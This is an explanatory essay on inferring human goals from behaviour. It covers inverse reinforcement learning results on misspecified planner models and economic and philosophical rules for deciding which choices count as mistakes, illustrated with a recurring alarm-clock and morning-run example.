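Suppose "nearly rational" means that the person's regret is small, so the reward they get is always within ε of the best they could have gotten. The overseer can test this assumption on the three degenerate pairs that Occam's razor did not rule out.

Assuming that people are nearly rational rules out the pair in which the person wants the opposite of what they do, because someone who always picks the worst action has the largest possible regret. That alone is a good reason to make the assumption, since an overseer that believed this pair would do the most harm.

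The pair in which the person wants to do exactly what they do passes with a regret of zero, the lowest possible.

The pair in which the person wants nothing also passes, because no action is worse than another when every action is worth 0. The overseer could exclude the indifferent planner by requiring the planner to do well for every goal, but a perfectly rational planner with a suitable rule for breaking ties would still pass, and it produces the same behavior from the same empty reward function. The Boltzmann formula handles this case better because it implies that someone with no wants acts at random, and the person who turns off the alarm every morning clearly doesn't.

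Now let d be the amount by which that person values the run above staying in bed. If d is positive, they lose d every morning by staying in bed. An overseer that assumes a regret of at most 0.5 a morning can conclude that d is no more than 0.5, but not whether it is above or below zero. It does know that leaving the person alone loses them at most 0.5 a morning, a guarantee that an overseer with no assumption about the planner lacked. But it gets this guarantee by copying the person's choices, and the goal was to improve on them. Raising ε, the assumed limit on regret, would allow for someone with a stronger preference for running, but it would weaken the guarantee by the same amount.

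### Learning the bias from data

A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and finishes late. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that the Boltzmann formula doesn't settle what the student wanted. The student may have wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. Guessing at a specific bias can be worse. An overseer that attributed the lateness to a weakness for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

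Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. Theorem 1 rules this out without further assumptions, so they first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. A single planner must then fit behavior in thousands of tasks, so it is harder to tailor to a particular policy. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, because people probably have different habits for different kinds of task. For example, someone who finds the best route to work every day may still be very bad at using alarms.

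Assuming that a person uses the same planner across tasks doesn't rule out the sign flip, because they could pursue the opposite of their goals in every task. Shah and colleagues therefore added one of two further assumptions and used a different algorithm for each.

If the overseer knows the person's reward function on some tasks, it can use those tasks to train a neural network to predict behavior from a reward function. It then freezes the network and, for each remaining task, adjusts a guess at the reward function until the network's prediction matches what the person did.

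If the overseer knows none of the person's goals, it assumes that the person is close to optimal. It generates random tasks, computes perfect behavior for them, and trains the network to imitate that behavior. It uses the network to make a first guess at the person's rewards, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit what the person actually does, in the hope that the network will learn the person's biases while staying close to rational.

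The tests used 14×14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Twelve simulated demonstrators moved around the grids. Six of them were an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated present-biased planner, one that looked only a few steps ahead, and two that were overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would go as planned. The other six were copies of these that also made random, Boltzmann-style errors. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, and the one with known goals was given the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

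| How the overseer gets its planner | Demonstrators without random errors | Demonstrators with random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assumes the Boltzmann formula | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learns it from tasks with known goals | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learns it, starting from rationality | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learns it from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

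The last row is what we would expect from Theorem 1. Without a push toward rationality, the overseer found goals that were almost worthless, yet its planner and rewards were the best at predicting behavior. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, this overseer predicted 69% of the demonstrators' moves on average, compared with 61% for the one that started from rationality. Christiano's warning that predictive accuracy is the wrong target holds here.

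Starting from rationality and then learning raised the average from 67.0% to 86.4%, but nearly all of the gain came from demonstrators who made random errors. In each half of the table, this method did about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, which suggests it learned mostly how noisy the demonstrators were and little about their biases. Known goals helped more with the biases. For the two present-biased demonstrators who also made random errors, the overseer with known goals earned almost 99% of the possible reward, while the one that started from rationality earned about 76%.

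### What approximate planning costs

Learning a planner introduces errors, because a neural network only approximates planning. The network in these tests updates the value of each square ten times, using the values of the squares around it. In a walled grid 14 squares across, ten updates are probably too few to account for some distant rewards. When the overseer infers rewards from behavior, it distorts them to compensate for the network's mistakes.

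Shah and colleagues measured the loss from using the network by replacing it with a nearly exact calculation that assumed near-optimal behavior. When the demonstrator was optimal, this calculation scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the overseer with known goals and 88.5% for the one that started from rationality. They concluded that the loss from using the network is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

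That conclusion holds for demonstrators who make no random errors. The exact calculation averaged 95.8% on those six, five of whom had biases it did not account for. It averaged 48.1% on the six who did make random errors. Its average across all twelve was 71.9%, well below both learned planners.

The task also partly explains the high scores for biased demonstrators. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality works as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, because the overseer can then go there and stay. In these grids, a bias often changed only the demonstrator's route, whereas for the person with the alarm it changes the outcome.

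These 2019 experiments used small networks and no human data. Better networks should reduce the approximation error, but the overseer would still need another way to learn which tasks have known goals, and whether a person who plans well on those tasks also plans well on the others.

### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

Nobody's model of human planning will be exactly right, so an overseer needs to know how much error it can afford. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a precise question. Let f be the planner that the overseer assumes and g the real one. A person with the true reward function R\* behaves according to g(R\*), and the overseer looks for a reward function R_H that explains this behavior under its own assumption:

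f(R_H) = g(R\*).

The assumed planner f is *robust to misspecification* with g if every R_H that solves this equation is equivalent to R\*. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f can explain any behavior g produces, that f leads to the right answer when it is the true planner, and that f and g are different.

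Skalse and Abate then prove exactly which errors the standard assumptions tolerate.

| Assumed planner | Finds the right best policies only if the person … | Finds the right ranking of all policies only if the person … |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | is perfectly rational | (not guaranteed even then) |
| Boltzmann | takes the best action most often in every state | follows the Boltzmann formula, with any β |
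| Causal entropy | (no simple description) | follows the causal entropy formula, with any weight on randomness |

In the Boltzmann row, these conditions are also sufficient, provided that the person takes every action at least occasionally.

An overseer can correctly identify a person's best option and still misrank the others, which matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose an evening run is worth 3 to someone, a morning run 2 and staying in bed 1. They choose the evening run 50% of the time, bed 30% and the morning run 20%. An overseer that assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often, correctly concludes that the evening run is best but wrongly concludes that bed is better than a morning run. If the running club cancels its evening runs, the overseer will help the person stay in bed, even though a morning run is worth more to them.

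To find the best policy, an overseer needs the best action to be the person's most frequent one in every state. The person can be careful in one state and careless in another, and their errors don't have to follow any formula. Under the Boltzmann formula, the most frequent action is the best one, so an overseer with the complete record will always recommend whatever the person already does most. It will tell someone who runs on 15 of 20 mornings to run on all 20, and someone who runs on 5 of 20 to give up running. Assuming this kind of near-rationality therefore lets an overseer correct departures from a person's habits, but it leaves the habits themselves in place, including the bad ones.

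An overseer may be able to tolerate this if bad habits are rare. If a person's usual action is wrong in one state out of a hundred, the overseer gives bad advice in that state and good advice in the other ninety-nine, at least while circumstances stay the same. How much harm the one mistake does depends on the state.

### Small errors with large effects

In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that nearly correct assumptions about the discount rate and about what each action leads to would give a nearly correct reward function. In 2024, they proved that this is not guaranteed. According to the abstract of their paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, even a slightly wrong planner can make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

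Skalse and Abate (2024) give the full argument in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. This distance limits the worst-case regret of optimizing one reward function when the other is true.

Skalse and Abate prove that no planner model in which behavior changes smoothly with the rewards can guarantee a small error in the inferred goal, however small the error in the observed behavior. The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options. With β = 1, someone who values a run 0.01 more than staying in bed runs on 50.25% of mornings. If the overseer measures 49.75%, it infers that staying in bed is better by 0.01, and the distance between the two reward functions is 1. A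 measurement error of this size is hard to avoid, because the standard error is half a percentage point even with 10,000 mornings of data.

This is less serious than it sounds, because the person loses only 0.01 units of value a morning from the mistake. But someone with a β of 0.01 who values the run one unit more than bed would also run on 50.25% of mornings, and they would lose one unit from the same mistake. An overseer that doesn't know β can't tell whether a nearly even split means that little is at stake or that the person chooses badly.

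Skalse and Abate note that such tiny rewards are unlikely, but requiring every reward function to have some minimum size doesn't restore the guarantee. A reward function can meet that requirement with large rewards that cancel out no matter what the person does, and the part that affects the person's choices can still be tiny.

### A wrong discount rate

Canceling rewards also explain the result about discounting. Suppose signing up on Sunday takes effort that counts as −1, the run on Monday is worth 2, and the person discounts Monday's rewards by 10%. Signing up is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8, and not signing up is worth 0. With β = 1, they sign up on 69% of Sundays.

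The overseer wrongly assumes that the person values Monday at 95%. It needs a pair of rewards that makes signing up worth 0.8 at that rate, and many pairs do.

| Inferred reward for signing up | Inferred reward for the run | Value of signing up at the assumed 95% | Value at the real 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| −37.2 | 40 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

Both rows fit the behavior perfectly under the overseer's assumption. But if someone later corrects the discount rate, an overseer who inferred the large rewards will conclude that the person should stop signing up.

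If the inferred reward for the run is r, correcting the rate lowers the value of signing up by 0.05 × r, so the conclusion reverses once r exceeds 16. If the overseer had assumed 90.5%, r would have to exceed 160. So if rewards can be arbitrarily large, a smaller error in the rate never rules out a reversal. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for any planner model that ignores canceling rewards, which includes all three standard ones. However close the two discount rates are, the guaranteed upper bound on the distance is never below 0.5.

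The theorem compares the two reward functions at one common discount rate. An overseer that keeps using its incorrect 95% rate in the same environment would still recommend signing up, because the error in the rewards compensates for the error in the rate. If the environment changes, the errors may no longer cancel. For example, if the club moves the run to Tuesday, the overseer with the large rewards values signing up at −37.2 + 0.95² × 40 = −1.1 and advises against it, while the person still values it at −1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.62.

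### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

A false assumption about the consequences of an action can do similar damage. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who steps right ends up to the right, upper right or lower right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Nobody could tell the two functions apart by watching how a person moves on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where a step to the right always succeeds, the first function gives 1 for that step and the second gives −1.

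An overseer that is wrong about the floor may therefore learn a goal that points in the wrong direction, and the theorem holds even if the floor is only very slightly slippery. The same applies when the person is wrong about their circumstances. For example, someone who misjudges on Sunday how tired they will be on Monday is planning for conditions they won't face.

These guarantees fail because the overseer allows every possible reward function. If it knew that rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on where the person lands, the floor example would not arise. An overseer that knew the run was worth no more than 10 would avoid the reversal in the sign-up example. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions can help, but only if the true reward function satisfies them, and they find that much of the sensitivity remains even with the restrictions.

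### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the same question and reach a more optimistic conclusion. They measure the error in the assumed planner by its *KL divergence* from the real one. The divergence is 0 when both planners give every action the same probability, and it grows as the assumed planner gets worse at predicting the person's actions.

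They first show that when actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, the overseer can infer a badly wrong goal even if the person's planner is arbitrarily close to the assumed one. For any finite set of observations, they construct a person whose every recorded action was the most likely one available, but whose true goal differs from the inferred one by a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

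The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the record. If the driver turned the wheel by 3.172 degrees, the constructed person is especially likely to turn it by exactly that much, but not by 3.171 degrees. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, which seems right.

They then prove that a condition called *strong log-concavity* rules out this kind of failure. Write θ for the numbers that describe the goal, such as the value of a run. The condition says that, for any action, the logarithm of its probability curves downward as θ changes, by at least some fixed amount c. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward grows can't become attractive again as it grows further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

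average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08. Halving the divergence halves the limit, so a better model of people gives a better guarantee about their goals. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, but they expect many natural biases to satisfy it.

They also limit the divergence itself when the person has the wrong discount rate or false beliefs about what actions do. These limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be very loose. In the sign-up example, with rewards of at most 2, the formula allows a divergence of up to 80, while the actual divergence is about 0.001.

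### Ten people and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues tested the prediction in small grids and in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. In simulations, they gave the player false beliefs about the engine's power or stopped the player's training early. The overseer had to infer the pad's location. Its error grew gradually with the divergence, and small divergences did not cause large errors.

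The researchers then collected flights from ten players and trained a program to imitate their flying. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an overseer that assumed near-optimal flying misjudged where the pad was. The overseer's estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitation program into the assumed planner.

This is encouraging, because the players' errors were real and the researchers knew the true goal. But the mixture ended with the human policy itself, so some improvement was almost inevitable. The test does show that nothing went badly wrong along the way. It also involved only one unknown number, the position of the pad. Kim, Jeong and colleagues studied pedestrians and drivers, whose goals were more complex. A more realistic planner changed the inferred rewards only slightly, but nobody had an independent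 record of what those people wanted.

### Why the two results differ

Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result on several grounds. It measures the error in a reward function by how far its values are from the true ones, but two reward functions can have similar values and make very different behavior optimal. It also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Finally, Skalse and Abate argue that it is unclear when real people would satisfy the strong log-concavity condition.

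The sign-up example shows what the condition requires. Suppose the overseer knows that signing up has a value of exactly −1, and only the value of the run, r, is unknown. It solves −1 + 0.95 × r = 0.8, using the wrong discount rate of 95%, and gets r = 1.89. The true value is 2, so a small error in the discount rate leads to a small error in the goal, as Hong and colleagues predict.

If both rewards are unknown, the overseer can raise the run's reward by 1 and lower the sign-up's by 0.95 without changing any probability, so the log-probability is flat in that direction. Strong log-concavity rules out flat directions, and therefore excludes the canceling rewards on which Skalse and Abate's results about discounting depend. Hong and colleagues set this ambiguity aside as a separate problem.

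So the two results are compatible. An overseer can tolerate small errors in its planner if it already knows most of what a person might want and only needs to estimate a few numbers, but it can't rely on this if it allows any reward function. Hong and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to a task like landing a spacecraft, where the possible goals are few and obvious. To apply it to a person's life as a whole, someone would first have to supply a short list of possible goals, which is itself a normative assumption.

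Neither result helps much in the alarm example. Suppose someone values the run one unit more than bed but stays in bed on 95% of mornings. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts that they will run on 73% of mornings. The divergence is about 1.06, a thousand times larger than for the discounting error. This person isn't close to the assumed planner in Hong and colleagues' sense, and also fails Skalse and Abate's test because their most frequent action, staying in bed, is the one they value less.

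### When irrationality helps

A bias is less of a problem if the overseer knows exactly what it is. Chan, Critch and Dragan studied this in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) by modeling biases as changes to the standard equation for planning ahead. Skalse and Abate cite that paper's experiments as evidence that a wrong model of how a person plans can cause large errors in the inferred goal, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Hong and colleagues highlight the paper's finding that an overseer that knows a person's irrationality can sometimes infer more about that person's goals than about the goals of someone who chooses perfectly.

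The earlier present-bias example, where getting up costs 8 units, shows how this is possible. A consistent person's behavior reveals only whether the run's later benefit, b, is above 8. The behavior of a naive person who counts later rewards at 84% reveals which of three ranges b is in: below 8, between 8 and about 9.5, or above about 9.5.

If b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20, the consistent person's behavior carries about 0.97 bits of information about it, and the naive person's about 1.30 bits. The naive person's mistake is informative because it happens only when the benefit is in a narrow range. The consistent person behaves the same way whether the run is barely worth the effort or well worth it.

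The overseer gets this extra information only if it assumes the right bias. Suppose the person really counts later rewards at 50% of their value, and the run brings a benefit of 15. They still sign up and then stay in bed. An overseer that assumes 84% concludes that the benefit is at most 9.5, so getting up would gain them no more than 1.5. If sending a friend to the door would cause the person 3 units of annoyance, the overseer will decide against it, although the run would have left them 4 units better off even after the annoyance.

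## Who decides which choices count as mistakes?

Suppose someone will pay up to $3 for a box of chocolates in one situation and up to $5 in another. Armstrong considers three possible reasons for the difference.

| What differs | Pays up to $3 | Pays up to $5 | Is the difference a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number the person has just thought about | Their social security number ends in 12 | It ends in 88 | Almost everyone would say yes |
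| The seller's manner | Very rude | Polite | People would disagree |
| The taste | Disgusting | Delicious | Almost everyone would say no |

The prices here are invented and the verdicts are Armstrong's predictions, but the effect of the number is real. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

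In each of these cases, an overseer that observes only behavior sees the price change when one detail changes. Even if it knows exactly how much each detail matters, it still has to decide whether to attribute the effect to the planner or the reward function. Most people would attribute the effect of the number to the planner and the effect of the taste to the reward function, but the effect of the seller's manner could go in either. A normative assumption can therefore take the form of a rule that labels some choices as errors, and economists and philosophers have proposed several such rules.

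### Revealed preference

The traditional rule in economics is that people want what they choose. Paul Samuelson introduced this idea, known as *revealed preference*, in 1938. If someone takes x when they could have had y, they prefer x. The rule requires consistency, so the same person must not take y on another occasion when x is available.

Under this rule, the person who turns off the alarm prefers bed, but on Sunday the same person chose the run. An economist could remove the contradiction by treating "a run chosen on Sunday" and "a run chosen on Monday" as different goods. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if every detail of the situation is part of the option, then each option is available only once, and no choice is a guide to any other.

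Kőszegi and Rabin show in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that even perfectly rational people's choices don't reveal what makes them better off, because people may care about which options they have as well as which one they take. In a deliberately absurd example, someone always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were the only option. Asking them to choose between having both options and having only death doesn't help, because they can still avoid death by choosing to have both.

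Someone who always shares with others when they can may enjoy giving, or may share only to avoid guilt and be happier without the opportunity. An overseer that arranges more opportunities to give would help this person in the first case and burden them in the second. Revealed preference works only if we also assume that the options people turn down don't affect them.

### Following choices only where they agree

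Bernheim and Rangel propose following people's choices where they agree and accepting ambiguity where they conflict. They describe each situation by the available options and an *ancillary condition*, a feature that may affect the choice but that someone choosing on the person's behalf should ignore. The order of a list is one example, and an arbitrary number is another. Option x is then *unambiguously chosen* over y, in symbols

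x P\* y,

if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition.

The person whose price depends on a number buys the chocolates at $2 and doesn't buy them at $6, whatever the number is, so the overseer should buy them at $2 and not at $6. At $4 the person's choice depends on the number, so the rule doesn't determine whether the overseer should buy them.

This ranking can't go in circles. Suppose that x P\* y, y P\* z and z P\* x, and that a person has to choose one of the three. P\* implies that they would never choose any of them, which is a contradiction. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no rule can rank more pairs of options than P\* without sometimes overruling a choice.

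Because P\* never overrules a choice, it can't identify mistakes. The person chooses the run over bed on Sunday and bed over the run on Monday, so neither is unambiguously better. P\* is most useful when such conflicts are small. As they shrink, its recommendations approach those of ordinary revealed preference.

Someone also has to decide which features are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the choice. A red car is red whoever chooses it, so its color belongs to the option. The taste of chocolate also belongs to the option, while the number matters only because the buyer has just thought about it. The rude seller is a hard case. If the overseer does the shopping, the person never has to meet the seller, but may still not want the seller to have their money. Bernheim and Rangel accept that different analysts will classify features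 differently.

### Discarding suspect choices

To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices people make when they misunderstand their options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right. Their behavior doesn't mean they want to be hit by a car. They wait when they are paying attention, and an overseer should follow that choice instead.

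On this definition, a mistake is a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices in situations that aren't suspect. Evidence that a situation is suspect can come from outside the choices themselves, such as from a test of what the person knew. Suppose someone chooses x when they hear the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the overseer should go with x.

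In the alarm example, the overseer's conclusion about what the person wants depends on which choice it discards. If a drowsy person can't think clearly about the benefits of a run, Monday's choice is suspect and they want to run. If a rested person can't imagine how tired they will be, Sunday's choice is suspect and they want to sleep. Bernheim and Rangel describe the same dispute between people who argue that distance protects a decision from temptation and people who argue that we appreciate a reward properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy."

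Asking the person on Sunday which of the two choices should count wouldn't settle whether distance makes choices better, because the answer would be another choice made at a distance. The overseer would need a reason to trust this choice over the original two, and asking the person again would raise the same problem.

### Bets that reveal false beliefs

Mistakes about facts are easier to identify because the overseer can check the facts. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) use bets to find out what someone believes, compare the belief with the true odds, and use the error to interpret the person's other choices.

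Suppose a fair coin has come up heads six times in a row. The person can bet on tails, which wins $1 with probability 0.45 if the next flip is tails, or on heads, which wins $1 with probability 0.55 if it is heads. If p is the probability they give to tails, they should bet on tails only if

0.45p > 0.55(1 − p), so p > 0.55.

Someone who bets on tails therefore seems to believe that tails is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy. They might instead value a dollar more if they win it on tails after a run of heads. That explanation fits the bet equally well, as Theorem 1 would lead us to expect, but few people would object to ruling it out.

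Once the overseer knows about the error, that knowledge can help it infer the person's tastes. Suppose that after six heads, the same person asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails, they ask for the reverse. Both times they ask for blueberries on the outcome they wrongly think is more likely, so they probably prefer blueberries. An overseer that attributed the original bets to a taste for betting on change couldn't infer from these requests which berry the person prefers.

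Kőszegi and Rabin apply the same method to people's beliefs about their own future choices. On Sunday, the overseer could offer the person in the alarm example a small, private bet on whether they will run the next morning. Someone who signs up only to look good would bet on staying in bed. If the person bets on running and then stays in bed, they probably made a false prediction. They may have underestimated their tiredness or the temptation to stay in bed, but the bet doesn't show which.

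Some evidence suggests that people make this kind of error. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment by Giordano and colleagues in which long-time heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had recently had a dose would pay significantly less than those who were deprived, although both were choosing for the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin take this as evidence that people who aren't craving a drug underestimate how strong the craving will be. That seems likely, but the same difference in price would appear if people who were craving the drug overestimated how strong their future craving would be.

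### What do people who follow the default want?

An overseer may see many people make one choice each, without seeing how any of them would choose in a different situation. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study what an observer can learn about such a group when its choices depend on the default. As an invented example, suppose 40% of workers join a pension plan when they have to opt in, and 90% of similar workers are in the plan when they have to opt out.

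Goldin and Reck assume that people who would make the same choice under both defaults are choosing what they want. If the default also never pushes anyone away from itself, the workers fall into three groups:

- 40% enroll even when they have to opt in, so they want the pension.
- 10% leave even when they have to opt out, so they don't want it.
- 50% follow the default, so their choices don't reveal what they want.

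If nobody in the last group wants the pension, 40% of all workers want it, and if everyone in that group does, 90% of all workers do. Among the workers who don't follow the default, 40/(40 + 10) = 80% want the pension. This is also the right figure for the whole workforce if those who follow the default want the same things as those who don't:

0.40 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.80.

Goldin and Reck warn that this condition is likely to fail in many cases. People may go against the default only when enough is at stake. If those who want the pension stand to gain a lot from it, most of them will opt in. Those who would be slightly better off without it may not bother to opt out. The people who follow the default would then be less likely than the rest to want the pension. If only 30% of them want it, the share of the whole workforce who want it falls to 55%. In real pension data, Goldin and Reck found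 a strong relationship between how sensitive employees were to the default and whether they wanted to enroll.

An experiment could reveal more about some of the people who follow the default. Suppose researchers ask workers to memorize a ten-digit number before they choose, and the share who opt in falls from 40% to 30% while the share who opt out falls from 10% to 7%. The distraction has made an additional 13% of workers follow the default, and about 77% of them (10 of the 13 percentage points) want the pension. The overseer still has to guess whether the 50% who followed the default without the distraction want the pension at a similar rate.

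Goldin and Reck's method also can't detect a mistake that people make under both defaults. Someone too impatient to save might refuse the pension whether or not they were enrolled by default, and the method would classify them as not wanting it. The same would happen if the running club signed everyone up automatically and the person still stayed in bed.

### Charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson considered the similar problem of how an interpreter could work out, from what people say, both what they believe and what their words mean. In one of his examples, a friend watches a ketch, a type of sailing boat, go by and admires the "yawl", which is a different type. The friend may have mistaken the boat for a yawl, or may use the word "yawl" for ketches. Davidson's *principle of charity* is to interpret people so that most of what they believe is true and consistent by the interpreter's own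 standards.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis applied charity to desires as well as beliefs. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl and tries to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. The interpreter should attribute to Karl beliefs and desires that give him good reasons for what he does, and that he ought to have, given his experience.

Charity rules out the degenerate pairs. A person with no wants has no reason to sign up for a run, and a person who wants the opposite of everything they do never acts for a good reason. A person who wants exactly what they do has a reason for every action, but it is hard to see why anyone would want, for its own sake, to sign up for runs and then miss them. Lewis argued in 1983 that an interpreter needs such limits on what people can reasonably want, because without them radically different interpretations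 would fit the same behavior.

Charity helps less with the three ordinary explanations of the alarm. If the person wants to run but gives in to sleep, they act against their own reasons. If they keep misjudging how tired they will be, they ignore the evidence of past mornings. If they sign up to look good, they may be rational but vain. To choose one, the overseer has to decide whether weakness, poor judgment or vanity is the most charitable thing to attribute to someone, and an overseer that gave the most weight to rationality would choose vanity.

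Richard Grandy suggested in 1973 that interpreters should instead assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected much as their own are. This *principle of humanity* allows for errors that the interpreter would also make. It would probably favor the explanation that the person gave in to sleep, since most people have done that themselves. But the answer then depends on the interpreter, and an AI system has no experience of struggling to get out of bed.

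Lewis doubted that two interpretations could both be perfect. He thought a proof that all the known constraints allowed two would only show that a constraint was missing. Davidson was more willing to accept several interpretations and compared choosing between them to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. That comparison works for rewards that differ only in scale, but not for interpretations that differ on whether to wake someone up.

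Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* uses a similar idea to make predictions. A person playing against a chess computer can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and chooses sensibly, without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires means being reliably predictable in this way. He accepted that two interpretations might work about equally well, with no deeper fact to show which was right. Armstrong regards dividing a person into a planner and a reward function as a form of the intentional stance, but his aim is to satisfy the person's preferences. A tie between interpretations matters more for that purpose, as it did with the sign flip.

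### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Many behavioral economists try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. They see no good reason to think that such an agent exists.

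In one experiment, students put a price on a coffee mug. Students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Those who could choose between the mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12, although both groups could leave with the same things. Such a large difference is hard to defend, but we can't tell from it which price is the mistake.

The same difficulty arises with expected utility theory, the usual theory of rational choice under risk. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. The theory rules out this combination, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $500,000 removed from each. It doesn't identify which of the two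 choices is wrong. People also disagree about whether there is a mistake at all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a more recent experiment in which many participants revised their choices to fit rules they wanted to follow.

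Infante and colleagues' main argument uses the example of Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They imagine giving Joe Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but leaving his feelings the same. He now knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If that doesn't settle which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore leave his choices just as dependent on how the food is arranged.

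This objection also applies to the search for a single reward function R behind a person's behavior, but it doesn't apply equally to every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has probably made a mistake, because the prices provide an objective standard. The coin's odds provide one for the gambler's fallacy. In the alarm example, an overseer could check whether the person misjudged how tired they would be, but has no similar way to check how much the person should care about comfort at six in the morning.

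Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden claimed that purified preferences have no psychological basis. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defense of such preferences they had criticized, disputed this, and they replied in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids part of the objection because it doesn't look for underlying goals. Bernheim defends this approach by arguing that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both face serious conceptual difficulties. But the rule gives no answer when choices conflict, and discarding suspect choices brings back the question of what counts as an error.

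In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent. The corrected preferences would be those a person ought to have, given everything they care about. She objects that there may be no single set of such preferences. Her example is someone choosing between three equally priced apartments.

| Apartment | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
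| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

The person prefers D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and closeness to nature, and C to E for its commute and closeness to nature. These preferences go in a circle, so at least one has to change. Reversing the preference for D over C makes C the best apartment, reversing E over D makes D the best, and reversing C over E makes E the best. The person may care about all three features without having decided how much each matters. Rationality then requires them to decide, but not in any particular way.

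If Thoma is right, an overseer can't calculate regret from a single true reward function in such a case, because there isn't one. It can still rule out some options. A fourth apartment that was smaller than C, had a longer commute and was farther from nature would be worse than C, however the person resolved their circular preferences.

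## Can people be asked what they want?

An overseer that can't tell which of a person's choices were mistakes could ask the person what they want. If someone skips every run but says they want to go and are annoyed with themselves each time they don't, most of us would believe them.

But answering a question is also behavior, so Theorem 1 still applies. For any reward function, some planner produces both the lie-ins and the answers. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) points out that one of the simplest explanations of a person who talks is that they are always rational and that their words are "speech acts", chosen for their effect, like a dishonest politician's. Psychology papers wouldn't help, because writing them was also human behavior.

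Asking people what they want lets an overseer choose among models of their irrationality only if the overseer adds an assumption. It could assume that what people say follows their goals more closely than what they do. Or it could make the weaker, more plausible assumption that people's words and actions depart from their goals in different ways.

### Two sources with different errors

Suppose the overseer asks the person two questions in private on Monday evening. The three explanations of the alarm predict the same behavior on Sunday and Monday but different answers to these questions.

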